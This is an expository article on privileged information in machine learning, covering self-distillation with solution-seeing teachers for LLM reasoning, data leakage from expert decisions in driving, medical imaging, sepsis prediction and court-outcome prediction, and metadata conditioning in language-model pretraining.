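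Reducing the weight of hard examples could even do harm. Sharmanska and colleagues justify it by assuming that an example that is hard to classify from the annotation is also hopeless to classify from the input. That assumption makes sense when the label is wrong, but a chess position may be hard because the answer depends on a blocked path or a piece that has moved several times. Such examples most need the underlying computation, so a method that ignores them would remove the errors that could train the model to perform it.

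The simulation with three relevant inputs out of 50 is a better model of how a derived annotation can help. The annotation identifies which quantities matter, so the learner needs fewer examples to find the rule. The annotation has to influence what the student learns from x, as it does through soft labels or extra targets. If the student receives the annotation as an input, the guarantees for SVM+ and generalized distillation don't apply, because neither method gives the student that input.

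These learning-rate results also leave out optimization. They consider only the number of examples and assume that training finds a good rule whenever the data identify one, which is not always true. Longer training removed the advantage of privileged information in some of Provodin and colleagues' tests, but it did not help networks learn parity without intermediate labels.

Researchers can separate the two kinds of benefit by varying the number of examples and the length of training independently. If the model trained without the annotation catches up after longer training on the same examples, the annotation was only speeding up optimization. If it catches up only with new examples, the annotation was reducing the number of examples needed. If neither helps it catch up, it may be stuck, and comparing its training error with that of the model trained with the annotation would help to show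 this.

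## Teachers that see the solution

A language model practising on mathematics problems can learn from a teacher model that is given worked solutions. The problem determines its answer, so the solution is a derived annotation, even if the model can't yet derive it. In generalized distillation, the teacher first has to learn from the annotations, whereas in privileged self-distillation it is a copy of the student with the solution added to its prompt.

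Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, proposed a version called on-policy self-distillation, which repeats four steps:

1. The student reads a problem x and writes an attempt.
2. A frozen copy of the original model reads the problem, a worked solution a, and an instruction to solve the problem in its own way.
3. This teacher writes nothing. It reads the student's attempt and, at each position, gives a probability for every possible next token.
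4. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

If h is the attempt so far and v is a possible next token, the loss at each position is

Σᵥ p_T(v | x, a, h) log [p_T(v | x, a, h) / p_S(v | x, h)]

and training minimises the average over all positions. Suppose the problem asks for the slope of 3x² + 2x − 5 at x = 2, and the student has written "6x +". The student gives the next token a 60 percent chance of being 2 and a 40 percent chance of being 5. The teacher has read that the derivative is 6x + 2, so it gives 95 and 5 percent. The loss is 0.95 log(0.95/0.60) + 0.05 log(0.05/0.40), or about 0.33. As Robert and Qader (2026), in *One Symptom, Three Levers*, explain, the gradient on each token's logit is proportional to the student's probability minus the teacher's. Here that is −0.35 for 2 and +0.35 for 5, so training makes 2 more likely.

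"On-policy" means the student writes the text it trains on. Under teacher forcing, a model sees only correct prefixes, but here the teacher also gives targets after the student's mistakes.

### The case for self-distillation

Zhao and colleagues compare their self-distillation method with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that rewards a model's correct attempts relative to its other attempts at the same problem. If all the attempts fail or all succeed, GRPO gives the model nothing to learn from. Within 100 training steps, this happened in more than half of their batches. Self-distillation gives the model a target for every token, even in a single failed attempt.

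The table gives average accuracy on three mathematics competitions.

| Qwen3 model | Before training | Imitating solutions | GRPO, best checkpoint | Self-distillation, step 100 | Self-distillation, best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 37.1% | 35.8% | 37.7% | 42.5% | 43.4% |
| 4 billion | 61.2% | 58.6% | 62.7% | 61.4% | 63.6% |
| 8 billion | 61.8% | 59.8% | 64.0% | 63.4% | 64.8% |

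Picking the best checkpoint by its test score inflates the results. At step 100, self-distillation beat GRPO's best checkpoint only for the smallest model. But self-distillation generated much less text, making one attempt of up to 1,024 tokens per problem, while GRPO made eight of up to 16,000 tokens each.

*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) bases its argument on language models' ability to learn from examples in a prompt. The model chose the right software tool in 42 percent of cases without a demonstration and in 100 percent with one. The researchers read 50 of the teacher's explanations and found valid reasoning in all of them.

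They also taught a model about natural disasters that happened after its training data ended. These facts are outside information, since the questions don't determine the answers. After self-distillation, the model answered 89 percent of questions fully correctly, compared with 80 percent after ordinary fine-tuning. On questions that depended on the new facts only indirectly, the scores were 98 and 80 percent. The method can therefore pass on information in the teacher's prompt, at least when the student can memorise it. It can also pass on habits that make no sense without that prompt, such as when some students began answers with "Based on the text..." although they had no text.

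In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026), the teacher reads feedback on the student's attempt, such as an error message from running its code. In one example, the student wrote a function that lists the numbers from 1 to n, and the feedback was "Don't include n." The teacher then lowered its probabilities mainly for the tokens responsible for the mistake. On a set of programming problems, this method reached 48.8 percent accuracy, compared with 41.2 percent for GRPO.

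### An audit in four stages

A student's improvement doesn't show that it learned from the solution. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (Qiu and Agarwal, 2026) tests four conditions that such learning requires, using the same three sizes of Qwen3. The teacher must be able to use the solution (source), its token probabilities must reflect what is right (encoding), the student must learn from those probabilities (transmission), and the student must apply what it learned without the solution (expression).

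In the source stage, teachers received hard problems that the same model had failed in all 12 earlier attempts. They also received partial solutions that ended just after an error.

| Model | Hard problems solved, without / with solution | Recovery after an error, without / with solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 2.93% / 40.54% | 48.5% / 74.5% |
| 4 billion | 1.14% / 64.20% | 66.0% / 88.5% |
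| 8 billion | 0.00% / 58.57% | 63.0% / 88.5% |

Solutions to other problems didn't help, so the benefit came from the solution's content. But a third of the newly correct answers to the hard problems closely copied the solution. The teachers were also poor at recognising errors. Qiu and Agarwal asked whether partial solutions were correct so far, and teachers with the full solution flagged only 13.0 to 25.5 percent of the erroneous ones. A teacher can evidently get back to the right answer without identifying the error.

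Training uses the teacher's token probabilities, not its stated judgements, so the probabilities could still contain a useful signal about errors. In the encoding stage, the researchers found little evidence of one. The gap between the teacher's and student's probabilities was usually about as large on correct attempts as on incorrect ones. In another test, the student wrote four continuations from a point just before an error, and the researchers picked the one with the highest teacher probability relative to the student's. Compared with picking the one with the highest student probability, this raised the success rate by 5.7 percentage points for the smallest model but made no reliable difference for the others.

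The transmission stage depends on Qwen3 having two modes. In thinking mode, the model writes a long passage of reasoning before it answers, and in direct mode it answers without one. Zhao and colleagues had a teacher in thinking mode score attempts written in direct mode, so the teacher had two advantages, access to the solution and the use of thinking mode. Qiu and Agarwal separated the effects of these advantages by training some students with teachers that saw only the problem.

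The largest lasting gains came from this mix of modes, with students tested in direct mode. At step 20, teachers that saw the solution gave their students an advantage of 1 to 2 points. By step 100, the students whose teachers saw only the problem scored higher by 1.36, 15.21 and 8.60 points, from the smallest model to the largest, though the interval for the smallest model includes zero. Qiu and Agarwal call this pattern reasoning arbitrage, because the model improves its direct answers by learning from its own thinking mode.

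When teacher and student both use thinking mode, a teacher without the solution starts out identical to the student, so the loss is zero and the student doesn't change. Any effect of training therefore comes from giving the teacher the solution. In this setting, standard self-distillation raised students' accuracy on the training problems but lowered it by 1.92 to 3.57 points on competition problems.

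For the expression stage, Qiu and Agarwal trained students on verified corrections of their errors. The students became better at predicting corrections to new problems, but they recovered from errors less often than students trained with standard self-distillation. The test used only 20 to 25 held-out questions per model, and the original models already answered 86 to 92 percent of them correctly.

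### How much the solution adds

*What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?* (Zhang, Chow and colleagues, 2026) isolates the solution's contribution in more detail. It uses six versions of the privileged information for each of 5,319 problems, ranging from the bare answer to a complete reasoning trace, all with the same final answer. The student wrote its attempts in direct mode, the teacher scored them in thinking mode, and the test used thinking mode. The table shows how many points the smallest Qwen3 model gained after 100 steps.

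| What the teacher saw besides the problem | Gain |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.80 |
| The answer to a different problem | 1.67 |
| The answer | 2.41 |
| A polished solution | 3.10 |
| The complete reasoning trace | 2.38 |

Most of the gain occurred without a solution. The polished solution added 1.30 points (interval 0.20 to 2.41), which is not statistically significant after correcting for the six versions tested. In another model, SmolLM3, the complete trace added 2.0 points after 50 steps. By step 100, SmolLM3 scored below its starting level with or without the trace.

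*Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (Li, Xue and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for the same mix of modes. Averaged over three sizes of Qwen3, accuracy rose from 53.5 to 56.2 percent with the solution and to 55.4 percent without it.

Zhang and colleagues also tested their students in direct mode. The student whose teacher saw only the problem scored 10.81 points higher than the one whose teacher saw the complete trace, which agrees with Qiu and Agarwal. Part of this lead came from longer answers, since the order reversed when they graded only the first 4,000 tokens.

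### Why a teacher with the answer discourages checking

The best next step for a model that has the solution may be a bad one for a model that doesn't. Suppose a student can't tell which of two methods will work on a problem, and each works half the time. Its best move is to try one, check the result, and switch if necessary. A teacher with the solution goes straight to the right method and never checks. If the student learns to match the teacher on many such problems, it will pick each method half the time and stop checking, so it will fail on half the problems. The student could avoid this by working out the right method internally, but on hard problems it may need the written check.

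*Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (Kaur, Ri and colleagues, 2026) found evidence of this in models that write long reasoning. All five such models trained in thinking mode had lower average scores afterward, by 0.8 to 6.4 points. A comparison using the smallest Qwen3 model, which started at 37.2 percent, shows that the solution was responsible. Its score rose to 39.2 percent when it learned from the 8-billion-parameter model, but fell to 35.0 percent when that teacher also saw the solution. It fell to 30.8 percent when the teacher was a copy of the model itself that saw the solution.

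The mode used during training helps reconcile this with Zhao and colleagues' gains. In Kaur and colleagues' experiments, the 4-billion-parameter model's score in thinking mode stayed at about 59 percent when the model wrote its training attempts in direct mode, but fell to 53.2 percent when it wrote them in thinking mode.

Teachers with the solution gave low probabilities to words that introduce second thoughts. When a student wrote "but" in an attempt that ended correctly, the teacher gave the word a probability about 330,000 times lower than the student did (a log probability difference of 12.7). After training with such a teacher, the smallest model used "wait" 2.54 times per 1,000 tokens, down from 3.85. When the same teacher didn't have the solution, the rate hardly changed. The trained models matched or beat the originals when answers were limited to 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, but they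 lost their advantage or fell behind at limits of 32,000 tokens or more, where there is more room to check and start again.

### Ranking what the teacher sees

In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) rank privileged information by how much it reveals about a correct response. They measure this with the conditional mutual information I(y*; c | x), where c is the privileged information and y* is an ideal response. They gave a 7-billion-parameter model 100 problems it could sometimes solve, and counted how often its answers used any of ten words that express uncertainty, such as "wait" and "perhaps".

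| Added to the prompt | Accuracy | Length in tokens | Words of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| Only the final write-up of a solution | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| An answer the model wrote after reading the full solution | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 |
| The full solution, with its reasoning | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 |

The full solution must rank highest, because the two middle options derive from it. The order of those two fits the results but doesn't follow from the mathematics. A solution adds information about which of many correct responses to write, and it saves the model computation. The measure can't be about the final answer alone, because the problem already determines that answer.

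The final write-up normally states the answer, yet the model kept most of its words of uncertainty after reading it. So a complete line of reasoning to follow seems to remove the checking more than the answer itself does. Kaur and colleagues' results support this, since teachers that saw only the final answer did less harm than those that saw a full solution. But when Zhang and colleagues switched the student's training attempts to thinking mode, gains turned into losses even when the teacher saw only the answer.

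Kim and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on 800 correct answers. Training on answers written without help lowered its score on the AIME 2024 competition slightly, from 54.8 to 51.0 percent, while training on answers written with the full solution in the prompt lowered it to 20.2 percent. The answers written with the solution were also about a sixth as long, so the missing words of uncertainty may not be the cause of the larger drop.

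*Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) tested this more directly by fine-tuning models on their own reasoning, written with expressions of uncertainty suppressed. AIME 2024 scores fell in all four models, in one case from 50 to 30 percent. However, Zhang and colleagues found that teachers discouraged words of reconsideration both when students improved and when they got worse. Weakening the training signal on those words hardly changed how often students used them. Losing the words may be a sign of a broader change in how the model searches for an answer, and restoring them alone may not reverse that change.

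### Proposed remedies

*Adaptive Teacher Exposure for Self-Distillation in LLM Reasoning* (2026) criticizes later methods for showing the teacher the complete solution by default, without justifying that choice. In *MASS*, Liu, Delafrooz Noroozi and Madhow (2026) hide parts of the solution instead. They divide it into short spans and make several copies, each with different randomly chosen spans hidden. The teacher scores the student's attempt once with each copy, and the student learns from the average. If the teacher gives factoring a probability of 90 percent with one copy and 30 percent with another, the target is 60 percent, which leaves room for other ways of solving the problem.

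An average over a few copies is noisy, so MASS also gives each position a weight. Let S be the estimated squared size of the correction to the student's probabilities, and V the estimated squared error from using so few copies. The weight is S/(S + V), leaving out one further term. With S = 0.03 and V = 0.01, the student gets 75 percent of the correction. MASS learns which spans influence the teacher most and adjusts how often it hides them.

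On three competitions, MASS raised the smallest Qwen3 model's average score from 37.0 to 46.4 percent, while standard self-distillation raised it to 41.2 percent. For the 8-billion-parameter model, MASS raised the average from 66.0 to 73.2 percent, and standard self-distillation raised it to 69.0 percent. The use of words expressing uncertainty fell slightly and then recovered. The main comparison doesn't include a teacher that saw only the problem, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the parts of the solution that the teacher saw.

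Qiu and Agarwal's audit provides better evidence for another remedy, Shen and colleagues' Purified OPSD. This method reduces the part of the teacher's signal that comes only from the solution and keeps the target close to the original model's predictions. When teacher and student were both in thinking mode, students trained with Purified OPSD finished 0.74 to 1.86 points above their starting level, while those trained with standard self-distillation finished below it. A teacher without the solution would have taught them nothing in this setting, so the gain shows that a solution can help when the method limits its influence.

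In *Steering the Teacher*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) edit the teacher's activations while it scores attempts. They suppress a direction associated with referring to the solution and strengthen one associated with reconsidering. Compared with the original model, the resulting students reconsidered about as often and were no more likely to cite a solution they couldn't see. They were also more accurate than students trained with standard self-distillation.

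### Hints in reinforcement learning

Hints could also help reinforcement learning get started on problems that a model always fails. If all eight attempts fail, each has a reward of 0, equal to the group's average, so the model learns nothing from them under GRPO. If a hint in the prompt lets two attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, and each success scores 0.75 above it. But the hint is an extra input, so learning to solve the problem with it may not improve the model's answers without it. Mixing in prompts without the hint would be a form of annotation dropout.

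Hübotter and colleagues avoid this gap by giving the hint only to the teacher, so the student always practises on the bare problem. On science questions and tool use, the hint was one of the model's own successful attempts at the problem. The trained models averaged 70.2 percent on new questions without hints, compared with 66.6 percent for GRPO. The method also helped with programming questions so hard that 64 attempts had less than a 3 percent chance of including a correct one. When the model trained on feedback from its failed attempts at a single question, it found a solution in about a third as many attempts as repeated sampling needed. It then succeeded without the feedback in its prompt, though this was on the same question it had trained on. Kaur and colleagues note that the developers of Composer 2.5, a coding model, also put short hints in the teacher's prompt.

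*Self-Supervised On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (Tan and Hong, 2026) combines this idea with GRPO. The teacher reads the shortest correct attempt in each group and scores the opening of the longest wrong one. The 8-billion-parameter student averaged 65.6 percent on three competitions without hints, compared with 64.0 percent for GRPO alone and 64.8 percent for self-distillation from outside solutions. Outside solutions worked better for the smaller models, perhaps because those models' own successes are less reliable. The extra loss is weighted in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is the share of attempts that succeed. The weight is zero when every attempt fails, so the method can't help a model solve a problem for the first time.

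## Leakage cases in which models read the expert's conclusion

In privileged self-distillation, researchers know that the finished model won't have solutions, so they test it without them. Leakage is harder to notice because the extra information is in the test data too. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) defines leakage as a spurious relationship between a model's inputs and its target that arises from how researchers collected, sampled or processed the data. The relationship doesn't hold in the conditions the researchers want to draw conclusions about, so test scores are usually too high.

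Leaked information can fail in real use because it is missing, as when a model learns from scans that a clinician has marked but then has to work on unmarked ones. It can also fail because it appears only after the decision the model was meant to inform, or because it depends on the model's own output, which makes it circular.

Some misleading patterns are accidental correlations that don't reflect anyone's judgement. A cancer hospital has more patients with cancer and may use a different scanner, so a model can learn to recognise the scanner instead of the disease. Kapoor and Narayanan's definition of leakage includes some of these correlations. A narrower kind of leakage occurs in driving, medicine and law when an expert has already reached a conclusion and left a trace of it in the data. The expert often worked from much the same evidence as the model, so the trace is close to a derived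 annotation and can account for most of the answer.

### The brake light on the dashboard

In imitation learning, a model learns to act by predicting what a demonstrator did in each situation. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a model that learns to drive from images of the road and the dashboard. A dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes. The driver brakes because of a pedestrian, but the model can predict the braking from the light.

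Suppose the camera takes ten images a second, and the light shows whether the driver was braking in the previous image. In 10,000 images, the driver brakes ten times for three seconds each. The rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong only in the 20 images where braking starts or stops, so it is 99.8 percent accurate. On the road, a model that follows this rule never brakes, because the light stays off until the model brakes.

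De Haan and colleagues tested the effect from the brake light thought experiment in five simulated tasks: driving a car up a hill (MountainCar), controlling a one-legged robot (Hopper), and playing three Atari games. The demonstrators were programs trained by reinforcement learning. One version of each model also received the demonstrator's previous action, which appeared in the Atari games as a small number on the screen.

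Models trained with and without the previous action as an input both predicted the demonstrator's actions in new recordings almost perfectly. When the models had to act on their own, those given the previous action either needed many more demonstrations to match the others or never matched them. In Pong, the model given the previous action had a lower prediction error but a worse game score.

De Haan and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which Dequan Wang and others trained two models to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. Both received an overhead view of the road, and one also received the car's recent positions.

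| Measure | With recent positions | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Error on recorded driving | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The model with more information again predicted better but drove worse. This evidence is weaker than the evidence from the simulated tasks, because the collision counts varied widely and recent positions reveal more than just the driver's past actions.

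Recordings alone may not reveal which input leaks the expert's decision. In MountainCar, the previous action carried 0.654 bits of information about the next one, which is more than one of the two inputs the demonstrator actually used (0.377 bits) and less than the other (0.707 bits). A better test is to switch the brake light on by hand and see whether the driver reacts. This is like giving a model a false annotation, except that it tests the expert.

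In their remedy, De Haan and colleagues first train one model on random subsets of its inputs and tell it which inputs are missing. With n inputs there are 2ⁿ subsets, or eight in MountainCar. The model then acts using different subsets, and a linear regression on the total rewards estimates whether each input helps or hurts. The final model keeps only the inputs that help.

In MountainCar and Hopper, the remedy identified the correct inputs within tens of attempts and brought performance close to that of a model without the leak. For the Atari games, a separate network first compressed the screen into 30 or 50 numbers. With the remedy, performance matched that of a model without the leak in two games and improved in the third.

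The first stage is a form of annotation dropout. Used alone, it was less effective and helped in only one of the Atari games. Dropout teaches a model to act without the previous action, but the model can still copy that action whenever it is available, and in this setting it is always available. Researchers could remove the leaking input if they knew which one it was.

All these tests of the remedy used simulated tasks with deliberately added leaks. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) describes the problem as unsolved in robotics and driving. For example, a driving model that reads the car's speed can learn that a stopped car stays stopped. Most cases have needed their own fix, and none of these fixes has been shown to work on another case. The general alternative, repeatedly asking an expert what to do in the situations the model gets into, is expensive.

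### Marks on ultrasound images

During an ultrasound examination, the sonographer finds the right view, freezes the image, and adds text and calipers (markers for measuring). The marks show that an expert has already identified the view. In *Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Segmentation*, Lin, Weng and colleagues (2024) trained a model on marked fetal scans to outline organs, then tested it on marked scans and on copies with the marks painted out.

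The Dice score measures how well two outlines overlap. If P is the predicted area and T the true one, the score is 2|P ∩ T| / (|P| + |T|), so identical outlines score 100 percent.

| View | With marks | Without marks |
|---|---|---|
| Head | 77.0% | 70.9% |
| Abdomen | 82.1% | 78.9% |
| Femur | 93.8% | 91.8% |
| Cervix | 76.3% | 71.8% |

Painting out the marks could itself disturb the model, as blacked-out patches did in the brain-tumour scans. A second test by Lin and colleagues avoids this problem by comparing the model's outlines on the same frozen image before and after the sonographer added the marks. Across 110 recordings of real examinations, the outlines overlapped by an average of only 82 to 95 percent, depending on the view. For a model trained on images with the marks painted out, the overlap was 95 to 99 percent. These figures measure consistency, not accuracy, but they show that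 the marks alone changed the first model's output.

Relying on the marks is a mistake if the software has to outline organs during a live scan, before the marks exist, but it may do little harm if the software only measures organs in stored images that always have the marks.

Lin and colleagues list similar traces in other kinds of image, such as chest tubes that treat a collapsed lung and ink circles around suspicious skin lesions. The framing of a photograph can also be a trace, because someone who has found a lesion usually centres it. A model trained on centred photographs rarely marked skin near the edge of an image as part of a lesion. Training on randomly cropped photographs fixed this.

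### Treatment as a sign of sepsis

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients are more likely to survive if treatment starts early. The Epic sepsis model, one of the most widely used warning systems in US hospitals, calculates a risk score from a patient's health record every 20 minutes. Its inputs include antibiotic orders, which clinicians may place because they already suspect sepsis.

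*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) examined the model's scores for 77,582 hospital stays, 3,766 of them with sepsis. The study used each patient's highest score before a cut-off time and moved the cut-off earlier. AUROC is the probability that a random patient with sepsis has a higher score than a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

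| Scores counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before the first sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Researchers usually stop counting scores when the patient meets the sepsis criteria, as in the second row. But in 84.8 percent of sepsis cases, clinicians had already ordered a treatment or a related test by then. The second row therefore includes many scores that came too late to alert anyone.

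The fall from 0.62 to 0.47 comes partly from losing the clinicians' actions and partly from having less data earlier in the stay. Kamran and colleagues therefore trained a simple comparison model on vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without any orders. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, so both models were close to chance before treatment began. If the comparison model's drop of 0.09 reflects the difficulty of predicting earlier, only about 0.06 of the Epic model's drop of 0.15 is due to its reliance on clinicians.

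The target can also be late, in which case even a model that predicts it perfectly could give its warning too late. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a survey in which 153 clinicians read descriptions based on eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met Sepsis-3, a common definition of sepsis that many models use as their training label.

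Treatment is therefore a poor input for an early warning system, though it would be a reasonable one for counting a hospital's past sepsis cases.

### When a clinician's judgement is legitimate evidence

In *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021) asked how well a model can predict outcomes without test results or vital signs. Using 42.9 million hospital stays, they gave their models demographic and admission details and the first day's billing charges, which list the tests, drugs and services that clinicians ordered. They compared these models with published ones that used full medical records.

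The table's last column applies Garg's calculation for probes, with chance (0.5) as the floor and the full-record score as the ceiling.

| Outcome | AUROC from charges | AUROC from full records | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 | 87% |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 | 78% |
| Long stay | 0.82 | 0.86 | 89% |

Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues conclude that models with full records may also get much of their accuracy from clinicians' decisions. Their findings are consistent with this but don't establish it. Orders and test results overlap, so a full-record model could reach similar accuracy using the test results. Demographic and admission details alone accounted for most of the accuracy, so the orders contributed less than the table suggests. The full-record models came from two hospitals, while the charges came from 973. Removing the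 orders from a full-record model would test the conclusion more directly.

Other evidence also suggests that the decision to order a test is informative. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues cite a finding that patients with a normal white blood cell count from a test done at an unusual time had lower three-year survival than patients with abnormal counts. A clinician who orders a blood test in the middle of the night is probably worried about the patient.

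This can mislead a clinician who relies on the model. Suppose a doctor suspects a serious condition and orders a test, which comes back normal. The doctor rules out the condition, but the model may still predict a high risk because the doctor ordered the test.

The same information is useful to a hospital manager planning beds and staff, because the orders already exist when the manager needs the forecast and the manager doesn't otherwise know what each doctor suspects. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues recommend this kind of use. They also point out that a patient's prognosis depends partly on treatment decisions. A diagnosis is different because the underlying illness generally doesn't depend on what the doctor believes.

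Even a legitimate model of this kind depends on the habits of local doctors. Doctors at another hospital may order the same test for different reasons, so the model may need retraining there.

Whether an input is legitimate therefore depends on the task. Kapoor and Narayanan describe a study that used prescriptions for blood-pressure drugs to predict high blood pressure. A new patient wouldn't yet have a prescription, and a patient who had one would have little need for the prediction. The same prescriptions could be a reasonable input for predicting strokes.

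### Court facts written after the ruling

The European Court of Human Rights decides whether countries have violated people's rights. In *Predicting judicial decisions of the European Court of Human Rights*, Aletras, Tsarapatsanis and colleagues (2016) trained classifiers on the text of 584 cases, leaving out the section that announces the outcome. The court had found a violation in half of the cases, so guessing would be 50 percent accurate. The classifiers reached 79 percent with the best combination of inputs. They reached 76 percent using only the court's account of the circumstances, but 62 percent using only the section on legal arguments, partly because many cases had no such section.

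The court itself writes the account of the circumstances and publishes it as part of the judgment. Aletras and colleagues acknowledged that the court might choose its wording to fit the outcome, and said they used judgments because they had no access to the original applications. They expected the effect to be limited because the court mostly relies on facts that national courts have already established and the parties rarely dispute, and it has to present those facts neutrally.

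Medvedeva, Üstun and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Judgement Forecasting for Pending Applications*, tested how much the source of the facts matters. When the court notifies a government of a complaint, it publishes a summary of the applicant's account and its questions to the government, often years before the ruling. The researchers trained models on these early summaries and, separately, on the facts in the final decisions for the same cases. They always tested on cases decided after those in the training data.

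The table gives the results for one of the three models, a language model adapted to long documents. For each of the two outcomes, an F-score combines the share of the model's predictions of that outcome that were right with the share of cases with that outcome that it found. The table reports the average of the two scores.

| Year of the test cases | F-score from early summaries | F-score from final facts |
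|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| 2017 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| 2018 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| 2019 | 0.64 | 0.92 |
| 2020 | 0.60 | 0.56 |

Final facts gave much better results in every year except 2020, when their scores fell sharply. Medvedeva and colleagues found no changes in the court's cases or practices that could explain the drop.

The final facts are slightly longer, averaging about 2,000 words compared with 1,800. To check whether length mattered, the researchers cut words from the middle of the final facts and retrained a simpler model. Its F-score for 2019 rose from 0.79 to 0.83, and its scores for 2018 and 2020 fell by 0.01. They concluded that the ruling affects how the court writes the facts.

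But the final facts also include the government's side and what the court learned from its investigation, so some of the gap probably comes from real evidence that the early summaries lack. Testing a summary written after both sides had given evidence, but before the judges decided, would help separate the effect of that evidence from the influence of the ruling.

Medvedeva and colleagues also point to a plainer error in Aletras and colleagues' data. The input still included some of the court's arguments that mentioned the outcome, which made the accuracy too high.

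Such data are common in this field. Medvedeva and McBride (2023), in *Legal Judgment Prediction*, reviewed 171 papers that set out to predict court decisions. Only 12 used data suitable for predicting a future ruling, and another three might have. Some papers that used the text of judgments reported accuracy as high as 99 percent. Only one paper that used text from before the decision exceeded 70 percent.

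Facts from a judgment are suitable for studying which circumstances tend to go with which rulings, but a lawyer advising a client before the ruling can't use them because the court hasn't written them yet. Medvedeva and McBride accept that developers may still train on such facts, provided they test the model on information a real user would have.

### How common leakage is

Kapoor and Narayanan collected reviews that had found errors in scientific uses of machine learning, and every review reported leakage. They also re-examined political science papers that claimed complex models were much better than logistic regression, a simple statistical method, at predicting civil wars. One paper had used stand-ins for the outcome as inputs, and others had mixed training and test data when filling in missing values. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models were not substantially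 better.

Their 2023 survey covered 17 fields and 294 affected papers. The running list on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, last updated in May 2024, covers 30 fields and 648 papers. Law accounts for 156 of them, which is Medvedeva and McBride's 171 papers minus the 12 suitable and three uncertain ones.

In AI Snake Oil's *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, Kapoor and Narayanan suggest that the total is a vast underestimate, because researchers who look for leakage systematically often find it in most of the papers they sample. The list combines existing reviews and isn't a random sample of papers, so it can't give an overall rate.

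The total covers eight types of leakage, including simple mistakes such as testing a model on its own training data, so it doesn't measure how often models read an expert's conclusion either. Only seven of the 41 reviews on the list report the type closest to the driving, medical and legal cases, which is the use of inputs that shouldn't be available for the task.

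## Labels placed before a document

Language model developers sometimes place a label before each training document, such as the address of the website it came from. This practice, called metadata conditioning, is similar to leakage, except that leakage puts information about the answer into training data by mistake. The labels are privileged information, since the finished model usually works without them. Many are also close to derived annotations, because a reader can often infer them from the text, for example by telling an encyclopedia article from a forum post.

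### The order of label and text

Let t be a text and j its label. The chain rule of probability splits their joint probability in two ways:

log p(t, j) = log p(j) + log p(t | j) = log p(t) + log p(j | t)

Suppose half of all documents come from a recipe site and half from a chemistry site, and "Mix" is the first word of 80 percent of the recipes and 20 percent of the chemistry pages. For a recipe that starts with "Mix", a model that has learned these frequencies has a total loss of 1.32 bits on the label and first word, whichever comes first. If the label comes first, the loss is 1 bit on the label and 0.32 bits on the word. If the word comes first, the model loses 1 bit on it, since half of all documents start with "Mix", and then 0.32 bits on the label.

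The two orders train different skills, however. With the label first, predicting the label teaches the model only how common each site is, and predicting the text teaches it what each site's pages look like. With the label last, the model has to work out the site from the text, so the label is an extra target. (A judgement in running text often comes after some of its evidence and before the rest.)

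Text without any label also trains this inference, but indirectly. The best prediction of the next word is

p(next | text so far) = Σⱼ p(next | text so far, j) p(j | text so far)

If 80 percent of the pages that start with "Mix" are from a recipe site and the rest are from a chemistry site, a model needs that 0.8 to predict the next word correctly. For example, if "flour" comes next in 30 percent of those recipes and never on the chemistry pages, its probability after "Mix" is 0.8 × 0.3, or 24 percent. When a label naming the site comes first, the model no longer has to infer the site from "Mix", so errors in predicting "flour" don't train it to do so.

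### Source addresses

*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method called MeCo. For the first 90 percent of training, MeCo puts the domain name of the source website before each document and computes the loss only on the document. For the last 10 percent, it uses documents without domain names. The table gives the average score on ten tests of knowledge and common sense for models with 1.6 billion parameters. None of the models received domain names during these tests.

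| Training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| 160 billion tokens, no addresses | 55.7 |
| 240 billion tokens, no addresses | 56.7 |
| 160 billion, addresses throughout | 50.3 |
| 160 billion, addresses on 90%, mixed at random | 56.4 |
| 160 billion, addresses on the first 90% (MeCo) | 56.7 |

MeCo matched ordinary training with 33 percent less text. It also helped with two other collections of web text and with models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, but Gao and colleagues ran each experiment only once.

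The model that always saw addresses in training did badly without them, like the chess model that saw a piece letter before every move. But a short period of training on plain text raised its score above that of ordinary training, so the unfamiliar format probably caused much of the drop.

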